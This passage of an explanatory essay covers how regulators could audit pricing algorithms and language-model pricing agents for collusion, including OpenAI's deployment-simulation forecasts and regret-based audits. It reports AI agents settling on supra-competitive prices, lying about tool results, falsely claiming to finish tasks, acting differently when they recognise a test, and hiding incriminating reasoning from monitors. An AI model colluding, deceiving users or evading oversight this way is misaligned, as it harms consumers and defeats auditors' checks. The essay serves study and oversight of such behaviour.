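But B could undercut A and earn 0.368 in every round, because A never responds, so nothing holds B to the high price. Den Boer and colleagues conclude that this price pattern doesn't prove a collusive equilibrium. An auditor who has both programs can avoid mistaking the pattern for proof by forcing each seller in turn to cut its price.

### Which disagreements concern definitions

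Much of the dispute is about what to call the agents' behaviour. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) uses "algorithmic collusion" for any prices above the competitive level. All these researchers find such prices in the 15-price market, so under that definition they would have no disagreement.

Two economists could agree on every entry in both tables and still disagree about whether the pair is colluding, because definitions of collusion differ. On a literal reading of Harrington's definition, most of the 1,024 pairs are colluding, because a seller that cuts its price for one period ends up worse off after its rival reacts. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso apply a stricter standard from the theory of repeated games, which requires the threatened response to make every departure unprofitable. den Boer and colleagues want each agent's rule to be the best reply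 to the other's. They also object to the statement that the agents "systematically" learn to collude, taking "systematically" to mean in every run.

Estimates of how much an opponent could gain by exploiting the agents also conflict. Calvano and colleagues report that in about half of their runs, each agent's policy was a best reply to the other's at the prices they had settled on. They found an average shortfall of 0.2 per cent from the best attainable profit and conclude that there is very little scope to exploit the agents, "no matter how smart the opponent is". That is hard to reconcile with gains of 17.5 or even 10.4 per cent. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso suggest that the earlier figure measures the gain from changing one price and then following the old policy, while theirs includes longer plans. They may well be right, but this is their interpretation of the other team's procedure.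 Computing both measures on the same tables would settle the matter.

An authority with both booksellers' tables can do that for its own case. If the authority reports how each seller reacts to price cuts and price rises, and how much the best plan would gain, a court can apply whichever legal definition it adopts.

### Courthoud's retraining test

*Algorithmic Collusion Detection* (Courthoud, 2021) tests for collusion by checking whether an agent can learn to exploit its rival. The experimenter freezes one agent and makes the other explore again to learn the most profitable response. The learning process is the same as in retraining, but the aim is to find a better policy rather than recover the old one. The exploring agent should learn to take advantage of the frozen one if it is colluding, but there is no better policy to find if the frozen agent is charging the competitive price.

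In Courthoud's simulations, agents retrained against a colluding rival earned more. As a placebo, he also retrained agents against a rival that always charged the competitive price, and they kept pricing competitively.

Courthoud therefore treats the chance of a higher profit as a sign of collusion, while Lopes de Moraes and De Losso treat it as evidence that nothing enforces the high price. Courthoud's test can produce both false positives and false negatives. It would flag a rival that always charges the monopoly price because it learned badly, since that rival is easy to exploit, even though it never punishes anyone. It would miss two grim-trigger sellers, a textbook case of collusion, because neither can gain by changing its policy. An auditor who finds a high price should therefore run the impulse-response test as well. If retraining brings no gain and price cuts lead to losses, the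 high price is well defended.

Courthoud also trained agents that saw only their own last price, as Eschenbaum and colleagues did. When he forced one of them to cut its price, its rival didn't react. The agent that had cut then lowered its price even further before returning to the old level, and lost money by doing so. Courthoud argues that this fits Harrington's definition, but acknowledges that it is odd for the offender to do the punishing. It seems a stretch to call this punishment when the other seller did nothing. An auditor should at least record whose price fell, because a chart of the average price would look much like one of a price war.

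Retraining against the real rival requires control of both programs. Courthoud proposes a version that needs only one firm's data and treats the program's exploratory prices as small experiments. For each state and price, the auditor takes the most recent profit in the log and the state that followed, computes the best policy from those figures, and compares it with the program's own. When the agents had colluded, the computed policy chose more competitive prices. But the results were noisy, and when the agents could see each other's prices, the computed policy didn't earn significantly more. The method also relies on a single observation for each state and price, which is little evidence for choosing a policy, and a program that never explores doesn't produce the observations it needs.

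### Language-model agents

A language-model agent has no table to look up, so an auditor has to rely on repeated runs. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put pairs of GPT-4 agents in the market that Calvano and colleagues had used, but did not restrict them to a fixed list of prices. Each run lasted 300 periods. In each period, an agent received its costs, a history of up to 100 periods showing both sellers' prices and its own sales and profits, and the notes it had written to itself in the previous period.

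The researchers compared two prompts that told the agent to maximise long-run profit. The first also told it not to do anything to undermine profitability, while the second added that pricing below a competitor usually sells more. Neither mentioned collusion or retaliation. Prices ended above the competitive level with both prompts, but the first led to much higher prices and to profits close to the monopoly level. In February 2026 the team reran the first prompt with GPT-5.2, and prices averaged 1.79, or about 0.70 on the collusion index.

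To look for rewards and punishments, Fish and colleagues estimated how each agent's price depended on the two previous prices:

price = constant + γ × own last price + δ × rival's last price

Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, repeated the experiment with the model DeepSeek-V3.1.

| Model and prompt | γ (own last price) | δ (rival's last price) |
|---|---|---|
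| GPT-4, first prompt | 0.484 | 0.103 |
| GPT-4, second prompt | 0.280 | 0.022 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, first prompt | 0.919 | 0.077 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, second prompt | 0.829 | 0.165 |

Fish and colleagues take the positive δ as consistent with rewards and punishments, but the reaction is small. With the first prompt, if a GPT-4 agent's rival cuts its price from 1.78 to 1.62, the agent's next price falls by 0.103 × 0.16, or less than 0.02. Q-learning agents cut by about 0.30. In the worked example, a one-period cut gained the seller 0.032. If the rival reacted only as strongly as GPT-4 did on average, the seller would lose about 0.016 in later periods, so the cut would still be profitable. GPT-4 may react much more strongly to large cuts than it does on average, and a regression on ordinary price movements could easily miss this.

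With DeepSeek-V3.1, the first prompt again led to higher prices, which ended above the competitive level in 76 per cent of runs, compared with 29 per cent for the second prompt. But the agents with lower prices reacted more strongly to their rivals. This is the reverse of the GPT-4 result and not what we'd expect if such reactions were keeping prices high. Garra cautions that the DeepSeek agents settled early, so the regression may mostly describe prices that hardly moved.

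In all these runs the agents chose their own prices, so something that affected both sellers could make one appear to react to the other. An auditor can avoid this by forcing the price cut in restored runs and using the original price as the placebo.

Fish and colleagues also tried making the agents less patient, much as Calvano and colleagues had done. They told agents with the second prompt that earlier profit is always preferable to later profit. The average price was 1.685, compared with 1.689 without the instruction. The instruction didn't specify how much less future profit was worth, so a fairly patient agent could follow it and still keep its price high. An auditor could try a sharper version by telling the agent that this is the final period. An agent that keeps its price up only to avoid retaliation should then cut it.

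The wording of a test can also change the behaviour the auditor wants to measure. When Garra added a warning that the market was being monitored, the collusion index for the first prompt fell from 0.569 to 0.242. Each condition had only seven runs, but an auditor would be wise to keep the restored agent's prompt exactly as it was in the field.

Forcing a price cut may also be the wrong test if agents have divided the market between them, as language-model agents that could sell several products did in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024). To test whether such agents punish deviations, an auditor would have to make one of them start selling the other's product.

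### What the agents' notes add

Language-model agents also leave written plans. Fish and colleagues collected 88,419 sentences from their GPT-4 agents' plans and found 239 that mentioned a price war, 221 of which they classed as being about avoiding one. Such sentences were more common with the first prompt, which also led to higher prices, but that doesn't show that the sentences affected the prices.

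The researchers restored the agents at an early period and replaced their plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war. They also erased the agents' other notes, in case those contradicted the new plan. Over 3,024 trials, the next price was 0.039 higher on average than in the original run. When they inserted sentences about undercutting instead, the price was 0.038 lower. Erasing the notes can't explain both results, since it was done in both experiments and the prices moved in opposite directions.

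The plans therefore influence what the agents charge, and an auditor can use them to decide what to test. But they explain only a small part of the high prices. An increase of 0.039 is less than a tenth of the gap between the competitive and monopoly prices, and only about one sentence in 370 mentioned a price war.

An agent may also avoid price wars without writing about them. The inserted sentences raised prices by 0.058 with the second prompt but by only 0.020 with the first, and Fish and colleagues suggest that agents with the first prompt were already inclined to avoid price wars. If they are right, the absence of such sentences from an agent's notes is poor evidence that it wasn't worried about retaliation. Even if an agent was worried, its rival might not have retaliated.

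Asking the agent directly is even less reliable. Fish and colleagues didn't ask how their agents would act in other situations, because earlier research had found that language models answer such questions badly. When they did ask ChatGPT whether it would lead a seller into collusion, it said it wouldn't.

Suppose the bookseller's agent wrote on 9 March, "Don't undercut, or they will follow us down." The authority can restore the agent to its state on 10 March, delete that sentence and have it choose a price 100 times, then repeat the test with the notes intact. If it undercuts 60 times without the sentence and 20 times with it, the sentence helped to keep the price up. If it undercuts about 20 times either way, the agent had some reason for its price other than the one it wrote down.

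## Measuring how closely the rerun matches the field

Suppose that in simulation, the restored language-model agent undercuts its rival 20 times in 100 with its notes intact. Before the authority can tell a court how often the agent would have undercut in the field, it needs to know how much simulated and field rates usually differ. It can't repeat March to find out, but it can rerun other episodes and measure how far the results are from what happened.

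OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has made this comparison on a large scale. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tested a method called Deployment Simulation, which forecasts how a new model will behave before the company releases it. They used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four successive models, dating from August 2025 to March 2026. The method has five steps:

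1. Sample real conversations with the old model and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. Keep everything before the cut fixed and have the new model write the next reply.
3. Have another language model check each reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about the results of a tool or producing banned sexual content.
4. Use the resulting rates as forecasts for the new model.
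5. After the release, run the same checks on the new model's real replies and compare.

This is resampling, except that a different agent takes over at the restart point.

### How good the forecasts were

For nine kinds of banned content, the researchers could compare Deployment Simulation with OpenAI's usual test, which uses prompts that had caused trouble before. Over three releases, the rate in the field rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. Deployment Simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them, and the usual test in 7. Its one miss was sexual content in GPT-5.2, where it predicted a fall but the rate rose from 53 to 89 per 100,000 replies. In the 14 cases with smaller changes, the simulation was right 8 times and the usual test 9 times, neither much better than chance.

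Forecast and field rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, across 60 pairs of rates. Correlation can be high even when the forecasts are wrong, and it would be 1 if every forecast were exactly five times too low. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a more useful figure, a median error of 1.5 times, which means a forecast of 15 or about 6.7 if the true rate is 10.

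The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic but behaves as though it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the field rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The previous model's rate had been 11.0, so a forecast of no change would have been too low by a factor of only 3.2.

Williams and colleagues had registered in advance the hypothesis that their GPT-5.4 forecasts would be more accurate than simply using the previous model's rates, but the data didn't support it. The simulation was more accurate for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but not on average. It was more accurate for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, and for 3 of the 9 whose rates changed less. Nobody knows before the release which rates will change more, so a forecaster can't use the simulation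 only where it works best.

An auditor faces the same problem with prices. If the bookseller charged 12.50 every day in March, the forecast "same as yesterday" is always right, and the auditor learns little from a simulation that also gives 12.50.

### Splitting the error

A forecast may be wrong because the simulation was unrealistic or because people asked the new model different things from those in the conversations used for the simulation. To separate the two causes, Williams and colleagues also reran GPT-5.4 on users' actual conversations with GPT-5.4.

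| Rate | Model that replies | Conversations | Replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | GPT-5.4 | From GPT-5.2 | Resampled |
| Same-model rerun | GPT-5.4 | From GPT-5.4 | Resampled |
| Field rate | GPT-5.4 | From GPT-5.4 | Original |

The last two rows have the same model and the same source of conversations, so any difference beyond sampling noise is fidelity error, the part that comes from differences between the simulation and the field. The first two rows have the same model and the same simulation, so the difference between them shows the effect of context. The two errors multiply:

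forecast / field rate = (forecast / same-model rerun) × (same-model rerun / field rate)

Suppose the field rate is 20, the change of context doubles it to 40, and the simulation then divides that by four, giving a forecast of 10. Someone who saw only the field rate and the forecast would think the simulation was off by a factor of two, when it is off by a factor of four, because the two errors partly cancel.

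In OpenAI's data, mismatches between the simulation and the field caused the largest errors, including most of the error for calculator hacking. With a perfectly faithful simulation, the worst GPT-5.4 forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they ran the model through different software than ChatGPT uses, a problem they have since corrected.

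An auditor who restores an agent from its own recorded history removes the error caused by context, at least for the agent's first reply, but not the fidelity error, which was the larger problem here.

Context still matters when the auditor estimates a rate over many situations. Rates of misbehaviour often varied more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next, although OpenAI was also adjusting its instructions to the models during those weeks. To support a claim about March, the auditor should therefore restart the agent from March conversations, even if the company has ten times as many from the autumn.

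### Telling noise from a bad simulation

Some of the gap between a rerun and the field is only chance, particularly for rare behaviour. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report for a later model, includes a test for this. Let k₁ be the number of incidents in the field sample and k₂ the number in the rerun. If the true rates are equal, the ratio of the two measured rates should fall between 1/R and R about 90 per cent of the time, where

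R = e^(1.645/√k) and k = 1/(1/k₁ + 1/k₂)

Suppose the auditor finds 7 false statements in 10,000 field messages and 14 in 10,000 resampled ones. Then k is 4.7 and R is 2.1, so the observed ratio of 2 could easily be due to chance. With 70 and 140 false statements in samples ten times as large, k is 47 and R is 1.27. The ratio is still 2, but now the simulation is almost certainly the cause.

OpenAI applied the test to a same-model rerun of GPT-5.5. For banned content, the median fidelity error was a factor of 1.2, and the errors were mostly consistent with noise. For behaviour such as deceiving the user, the median was a factor of 1.5, and several errors were too large to be noise. To predict what would change with GPT-5.6, the company compared a simulation of the new model with a simulation of the old one, rather than with field data. If the simulation halves both models' rates, the ratio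 between them is still correct. The placebo in a single restored episode works similarly.

The company couldn't fairly check its earlier forecasts for GPT-5.5, because it had changed the simulation too much since making them. An auditor should keep a working copy of the version that produced each forecast.

### Simulated tools

It is hardest to make a rerun match the field when the agent uses tools. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls that read or change files, and an auditor can't rerun it on the company's live systems, where it might repeat the damage under investigation. Williams and colleagues therefore had another language model simulate the tools' responses.

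Researchers tested how closely simulated reruns match real sessions, using about 120,000 recorded sessions in which OpenAI employees had used Codex, the company's coding agent. GPT-5.5 took over from GPT-5.4 for the last part of each session, using simulated tools. A language model judge then saw the real and simulated endings in random order and tried to pick the real one. At first it picked the simulated ending only 11.6 per cent of the time. The researchers then gave the tool simulator the original session, the code files as they stood at the time, a database of past tool calls with their responses, and read-only access to network services. This raised the figure to 49.5 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. In OpenAI's later test with GPT-5.6, it was 42 per cent.

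A simulated response can look real and still be wrong. If the bookseller had 40 copies in stock, no judge could tell that a reply of "35 copies" was simulated, but it might lead the agent to a different price. Comparing the rates of misbehaviour in the rerun and the field is a better check. When GPT-5.4 resampled its own coding sessions with simulated tools, the rates were close to those in the field. The original session also helps the simulator less as the agent departs from its recorded actions. This seriously limits auditors, who change something in the episode to see the agent do something else.

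The simulated tools also have to be consistent with one another over several steps. Long, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Traces to Agentic Worlds*, give the example of an agent that deletes a file and tries to open it many steps later. The simulator has to record the deletion and return an error, even though the delete command produced no output. Their system keeps a list of facts about the current episode, separate from its general knowledge of how the tools behave. To check the simulator, they take the actions an agent chose in the simulation and run them in the real environment to see whether they still work. An auditor could do this with a spare copy of the bookseller's shop software.

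The check can also run in the other direction. In *Trace2Eval*, Shi, Jie and colleagues (2026) rebuild a user's files and software from the record of a coding session, repeat the recorded tool calls there, and score how closely each result matches the original, from 0 to 1. The average score was 0.92, and they accepted 83 per cent of the rebuilt sets of files. A high average can still hide a failure that matters. If 19 of 20 calls match perfectly and the other scores 0 because it returns the wrong price for the rival, the session scores 0.95, but the auditor can't use it.

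### When the auditor has no private records

Unlike a competition authority, a university researcher or consumer group can't demand conversation logs. Williams and colleagues tested a public substitute, WildChat, which contains conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose users had agreed to publication in return for free access to older OpenAI models. They had newer models write the last reply in 100,000 of these conversations. The resulting estimates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. The researchers also used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave less, and were right 64 per cent of the time.

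In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) associate six kinds of misbehaviour with agents' work, such as lying about tools or falsely claiming to have finished a task. Predictions from public chats had errors about 37 times as large for these six as for the other kinds. About two-thirds of the WildChat conversations they used had at most two user messages, and 3 per cent consisted of a single greeting. Negotiating and pricing agents work over many steps with tools, so public chats are probably a poor substitute for their records.

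Outsiders usually can't read a model's private reasoning either. In tests by Williams and colleagues, the average error for deceptive and similar behaviour rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1 without that reasoning, a difference that could be due to chance. Sheahan and Carroll found that the error roughly tripled for one behaviour, presenting uncertain information as certain. We'd expect a larger increase there, since the reply alone often doesn't show how sure the model was.

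Outsiders may also be able to work inside the company. In November 2026, *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* described a six-week arrangement for staff from Transluce, an evaluation group, to work at OpenAI and examine how well the company's own tests capture deception and manipulation.

### Agents that recognise a test

An agent that behaves strategically considers how others will respond, including auditors. If an agent that cheats in the field can tell when it is in a rerun, it may behave well there, because in both settings it does what benefits it.

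Suppose an agent deceives buyers in 40 per cent of negotiations that it takes to be real and 5 per cent of those it takes to be tests. If it recognises a share d of the auditor's reruns as tests, the auditor will measure a rate of

40 × (1 − d) + 5 × d per cent

The result is about 38 per cent when d is 0.05 and 5 per cent when d is 1. Running more tests makes the wrong figure more precise but doesn't correct it.

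To measure how recognisable their reruns were, Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 read complete conversations and classify each as real use or a test. It flagged 5.38 per cent of the real conversations as tests, often because the user was trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork, and 5.12 per cent of the resampled conversations. It flagged between 98.9 and 100 per cent of the conversations from each group of standard tests, including all of the roughly 900 combined runs of a prisoner's dilemma, a game of dividing forces between battlefields, and a test for collusion between AI agents. An auditor who invents a pricing game and asks a language model to play it should therefore assume that the model can tell it is a test.

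A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about it unprompted. A monitor that read the model's written reasoning found no prisoner's dilemma runs in which the model said it was being tested for good behaviour, but found such statements in 14 per cent of the collusion test runs. Written reasoning is not a complete record, though, and it may be getting less informative. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than its predecessor to put incriminating information in its reasoning.

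In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) give reasons not to rely on one detector. They had 12 models judge a mixture of tests and real conversations. Given one of each, the models would rank the test as more test-like 76 to 89 per cent of the time. The same question worked well with some models and badly with others, so a low detection rate may only mean that the auditor asked the wrong question. They treat answers to direct questions as an upper limit on what a model would notice unasked, but this assumes that the model answers honestly.

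They also found that the style of the model that wrote the earlier messages affected the judgement, even after another model had rewritten up to the last nine messages. An auditor avoids this mismatch by restoring the original agent in its own conversation, but the mismatch returns if a different language model takes over the rival's side.

The auditor can measure how recognisable the test is by having several detectors read field episodes, unaltered reruns and reruns with a changed price. If the detectors flag 5 per cent of the field episodes and unaltered reruns as tests, but 60 per cent of the changed-price reruns, the change has probably revealed the test. Cutting a rival's price from 12.00 to 11.00 is less likely to reveal the test than cutting it to 0.01.

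A frozen pricing table has no such suspicions, though its designer could still have added code that detects a test, as Volkswagen did.

### Why these results do not validate a pricing rerun

Deployment Simulation estimates how often something happens across many conversations. A rerun can match that rate without reproducing what happened in each episode. Suppose an agent lied in 10 of 100 negotiations, and in the reruns it lies in 10 different ones. The rates are the same, but the reruns don't show which buyers the agent lied to. To support a claim about one episode, the auditor has to compare each rerun with the corresponding episode in the field.

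Agreement between the rates also doesn't show that either is correct. The same language model grades the field and simulation runs, partly by reading the agent's reasoning. If the agent hides its intentions equally well in both, the grader will miss the same share of lies in each, and the rates will still agree.

The method resamples only one reply, so the user never responds. Williams and colleagues report that simulating more turns didn't noticeably improve their estimates in early experiments. That may hold for banned content, which a model can produce in one reply, but a price war takes several periods and at least two sellers. Users may adapt to a new model over weeks, but they don't retaliate within the simulation.

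OpenAI's more recent work still leaves this gap. In September 2026 it used the method to compare GPT-6 Astra with the previous model on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, and found about 53 per cent fewer serious flags for GPT-6 Astra. The system card reporting this result describes the company's tests of communication between agents as still in development.

Reruns also can't measure very rare behaviour. OpenAI doesn't expect its experiments to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. This limit matters because an agent might need to manipulate a market only once.

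### A validation for several agents

An auditor can still borrow the main idea of forecasting episodes whose outcome somebody else knows. Suppose the authority has the two booksellers' records from January to June and wants to show how their programs respond to a price cut. Somebody outside the simulation team picks 30 episodes in which one seller's price moved sharply and withholds what happened next. The team can fit the substitute rival and the demand formula to the remaining records, except for days right beside a withheld episode, because prices on neighbouring days are often nearly the same.

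For each episode, the team restores the agent and the market as they were that morning and runs them forward 200 times with different seeds. It then states the probability of each outcome that everyone agreed on beforehand, such as the agent matching the price cut by the next day or its price recovering within ten days.

One fair way to score such a forecast is −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to what happened, so lower scores are better. Williams and colleagues used a score of this kind for their registered tests. If the rerun put the chance of a matching cut at 0.7 and the agent did match it, the score is 0.36. A forecast of 0.2 would have scored 1.61. The team should compare the rerun's average score with that of a simple rule, such as always forecasting the share of earlier cuts that the agent matched, because the simulated market has added nothing if the rerun can't beat that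 rule.

Next, the team splits the error among the agent, its rival and the market by simulating one at a time and taking the other two from the record.

| Simulated part | Taken from the record | Error it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Rival's prices, sales | Agent |
| Rival | Agent's prices, sales | Rival |
| Customers | Both sellers' prices | Market |
| All three | The starting point only | All three, with feedback |

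In the first three kinds of run, the team restores the recorded history before each day, as when measuring an action-match rate. In the fourth, the simulation runs freely after the first morning.

Small daily errors can grow when the sellers react to each other. Suppose each seller passes on 90 per cent of any change in the other's last price, and the substitute rival prices 1 penny too high each day. In a free run, the rival's price ends up 1/(1 − 0.9²) = 5.3 pence too high and the agent's 4.7 pence too high, even though the model of the agent is perfect. An auditor who looked only at the free run might blame the agent's restoration. If the real rival's program survives for some of the episodes, the team can also run those episodes twice, once with the real program and once with the substitute, to measure how much error the substitute adds over ten days.

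The acceptable error depends on the claim being tested. Suppose a purely competitive seller would respond to a given price cut by charging £11.80, and a seller punishing the cut would charge £11.30. A simulation that is typically wrong by 40 pence can't be used to distinguish them. The authority might require at least nine in ten forecasts to be within 15 pence of the actual price. The number of episodes tested also matters. By the same arithmetic as for restarts, 8 passes out of 8 are consistent, at 95 per cent confidence, with a true failure rate of up to 31 per cent, while 30 out of 30 lower that limit to about 10 per cent.

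The authority should finalize this standard, the list of outcomes and the simulation's code before anyone sees the withheld results. Williams and colleagues' study shows why. They registered their first forecasts on 6 March 2026, improved the simulation after GPT-5.4 came out, and registered new ones on 20 April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the field results. Afterwards they found that they had miscopied one of the previous model's rates as 74 per 100,000 instead of 268, which had made their method look better. With the inputs corrected, their average score went from slightly better than the no-change assumption to slightly worse. The paper reports the results at every stage, so readers can see this change.

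A successful validation also gives little evidence about conditions very different from those in the withheld episodes. If none of the 30 price cuts exceeded 5 per cent, the team has learned little about how the programs would respond to a cut of 25 per cent.

The simulation may pass only some of the tests. If its forecasts are accurate when only the agent is simulated but inaccurate in the free runs, the authority can report the agent's first reply to a price cut and leave out the price war that followed in the simulation.

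## Checking the conclusion from field records alone

An authority that can't restore the bookseller's program, or doesn't trust its simulation, still has the shop's records. These records have no fidelity error, because the customers and the rival were real. But they show only what the shop sold at the prices it charged, and most claims about collusion depend on what it would have sold at other prices.

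### Calibrated regret

Hartline and colleagues designed their 2024 audit as an alternative to the test inputs that Harrington proposed. The audit measures how much more a seller could have earned by charging other prices.

Suppose a book costs the shop 6. At a price of 10, the shop sells 20 copies in a period, for a profit of 80. At 9, it would sell 30 copies, for a profit of 90. The shop's regret is therefore 10 for each period in which it charges 10.

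Calibrated regret extends this to a whole record. The auditor picks one replacement for each price the seller used, applies it wherever the seller used that price, and looks for the set of replacements that would have earned the most:

R(c) = max over σ of (1/T) × Σ [ (σ(pₜ) − c) × xₜ(σ(pₜ)) − (pₜ − c) × xₜ(pₜ) ]

T is the number of periods, c is the seller's cost, pₜ is its price in period t, and σ gives the replacement for each price. xₜ(p) is the number of copies the seller would have sold at price p in period t, given what its rivals charged. If the shop charged 10 in nine periods out of ten and 9 in the tenth, the best plan replaces 10 with 9 and keeps 9 unchanged. That gains 10 in nine-tenths of the periods, so the calibrated regret is 9 per period.

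The calculation keeps the rivals' prices as they were, so a shop that stays at 10 because a cut would start a price war has the same regret as a shop that never discovered how well 9 would sell. The audit can detect a price that is too high to maximize the seller's short-run profit, but the authority can't use it to determine whether the threat of retaliation or bad learning kept the price there.

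Judging each price separately lets sellers respond to what they know. A hotel in a business district can charge more on weekdays, even if its competitors do too, as long as each price suits the days it is used. A weaker measure, best-in-hindsight regret, compares the seller's earnings only with those from the best single price. Hartline and colleagues show how a colluding seller could pass a test based on it. Two sellers, A and B, have costs of 0.1 and 0.2, and would charge about 0.50 and 0.55 if they competed. Instead, B always charges 0.66. A can recognise customers who won't pay much, and charges them 0.30 and everyone else 0.66. No single price would have earned A more, because A benefits from charging the two groups differently. But A would have earned more by charging 0.60 wherever it charged 0.66, so its calibrated regret is positive.

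### Why the seller has to vary its price

If the shop charged 10 in every period, nobody can tell from its records how many copies it would have sold at 9. The audit therefore requires the program to choose its prices partly at random and to log the probability of each price, the price it drew, and the sales in each period.

The auditor then divides the sales at each price by the probability of that price. Suppose the shop posts 9 with probability 0.1 and sells 30 copies whenever it does. The auditor counts 30/0.1 = 300 copies for those periods and zero for the rest, which averages 30 copies per period. This works because the random choice of price doesn't depend on how busy the day is. If the manager chose 9 only on slow days, this method would understate sales at that price.

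Randomising prices costs the seller money. A shop whose best price is 9 loses 10 whenever it posts 10, so posting 10 one time in ten costs it 1 per period on average. Good learning programs randomise to some extent anyway. In his review of the field, *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, Hartline (2026) proves that no deterministic program can guarantee that its regret shrinks towards zero in every environment, because an opponent who predicts its choice can always make that choice a bad one.

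### Passing and failing

The regulator sets a target r for regret. A seller passes if its estimated regret plus a margin for statistical error is at most 2r. With a target of 5, a seller with an estimated regret of 4 passes if the margin is 3 and fails if it is 8. A failure can therefore mean that the seller priced badly or only that it logged too little variation. Hartline and colleagues accept this because they think sellers should have to show that they aren't colluding.

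The amount of data that guarantees a reliable result is

T = 2 × ln(2k²/α) × (k × p_max / r)² × (1/π + 1)²

where k is the number of prices, α the accepted chance of error, p_max the highest price and π the smallest probability with which the program posts any price. Sales count as a share of potential customers. Suppose 100 people visit the shop each period, so a regret of 10 is 0.10 per visitor. To pass a shop with half that regret and fail one with all of it, at 95 per cent confidence, the formula requires about 197 million periods, even with only two prices and π = 0.1.

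That is a worst-case guarantee, and an auditor studying a steady market would probably need far less data. Still, the researchers concede that the data requirement is large and recommend the audit for online markets with very frequent sales. A bookseller that changes its price once a day would never produce enough data to meet the requirement.

### A cost that excuses the price

The regulator may not know what the book cost the shop. At a cost of 7, the shop would earn 3 × 20 = 60 by charging 10 and 2 × 30 = 60 by charging 9, so the regret is zero. If the assumed cost is c, the regret from charging 10 is 70 − 10c, which falls as c rises. The audit uses whichever cost in a permitted range gives the lowest regret, so this shop passes if the range includes 7.

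Hartline and colleagues acknowledge that sellers can collude by acting as though their costs were higher. A later paper, *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025), shows that a program can produce such a record even when its owner has entered the true cost. In 100 runs of a million rounds each, two Q-learning sellers with costs of 0.1 and 0.2 competed by choosing from 19 prices. They usually settled at 0.60 and 0.65, above the competitive 0.50 and 0.55. The first seller's estimated regret was about 0.012 at its true cost but only 0.003 at an assumed cost of 0.3. With a threshold of 0.006, the regulator would flag the seller at its true cost but clear it at the assumed cost.

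That comparison leaves out the error margin. With 19 prices and random exploration in 1 per cent of rounds, the margin would be about 150 after a million rounds, whereas the seller earned 0.169 per round. Under the full test, the seller would have failed at any assumed cost, and so would an honest seller that explored equally little.

The researchers recommend a separate investigation to narrow the range of costs and suggest requiring outside suppliers of pricing software to log the cost each customer enters. Wholesale invoices might be enough to establish a bookseller's costs. Costs would be harder to establish for a hotel or an airline, where the cost of filling one more room or seat depends on what else the firm could have done with it.

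### Prices the seller never tried

The 2024 audit required the program to have some chance of choosing every listed price in every round. Few sellers would want to post a price below cost, and some avoid particular prices for other reasons, such as preferring 2.99 to 3.00. The 2025 version drops this requirement. For any price the seller didn't try, it uses the outcome that would make regret highest while still being consistent with the data. The result is called the pessimistic regret.

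The assumption relies on customers not normally buying more when the price goes up. If the shop posts only 9 and 10, and sells 30 copies at 9, it would have sold at most 30 at 9.50. The auditor assumes it would have sold all 30, for a profit of 3.5 × 30 = 105 instead of 90, and counts a regret of 15 for charging 9. But the shop might have sold only 25 at 9.50, for a profit of 87.50, which would make 9 the better price. The shop can show this only by trying 9.50 now and then.

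For prices below the lowest one posted, the auditor assumes that every visitor would have bought. At a price of 8, that means 100 sales and a profit of 200. The shop still has to try any price that might have been better, but it no longer has to try 5, because selling below cost can't earn more. Hartline and colleagues prove that no audit could be more lenient and still reliably fail sellers whose regret persists. They also show that if a program changes its probabilities slowly, an auditor can estimate them from how often each price appears over time, which helps when the log contains only prices and sales.

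Both versions judge one run of the program. Suppose a program flips a coin when it starts, then either colludes or competes permanently. If it happened to compete, it passes, even if the auditor has found the coin flip in the code. Hartline and colleagues defend this partly by proving that no method can recover the regret of the program as a whole from the record of one run. An auditor who has the program could restart it ten times from before the coin flip, with less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of never seeing it collude.

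### High prices without threats

*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina, Roth and colleagues, 2024) challenges the idea that high prices require either threats or bad optimisation. In the paper's model, one seller uses a no-regret learning algorithm, and the other draws its prices from a fixed probability distribution and ignores its rival.

A simple case shows how this raises prices. Neither seller has any costs, customers buy from whoever is cheaper, and nobody will pay more than 10. Each period, seller B charges 10 with probability 0.51 and 5 with probability 0.49. Seller A's program learns what pays best against that:

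| A's price | How often A sells | A's average profit |
|---|---|---|
| 9.99 | 51% | 5.09 |
| 4.99 | 100% | 4.99 |

A settles at 9.99. B makes its sales when it charges 5, earning 0.49 × 5 = 2.45. Customers pay about 7.54 on average, although competition would have brought the price close to zero. B can do better by spreading its prices more cleverly, so that both sellers earn about 3.7 and customers pay about 7.4. The general proofs guarantee only a small fraction of the monopoly price, but in the researchers' numerical results the fraction is 2/e, or about 74 per cent.

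Neither program contains a threat, since B never reacts to A and A only moves towards whatever has earned it more. If A's program has no lasting calibrated regret, B can choose its probabilities so that neither seller would gain by switching to any other program. A law against retaliatory pricing wouldn't catch either seller. If an auditor restored B and forced A to cut its price, B wouldn't react.

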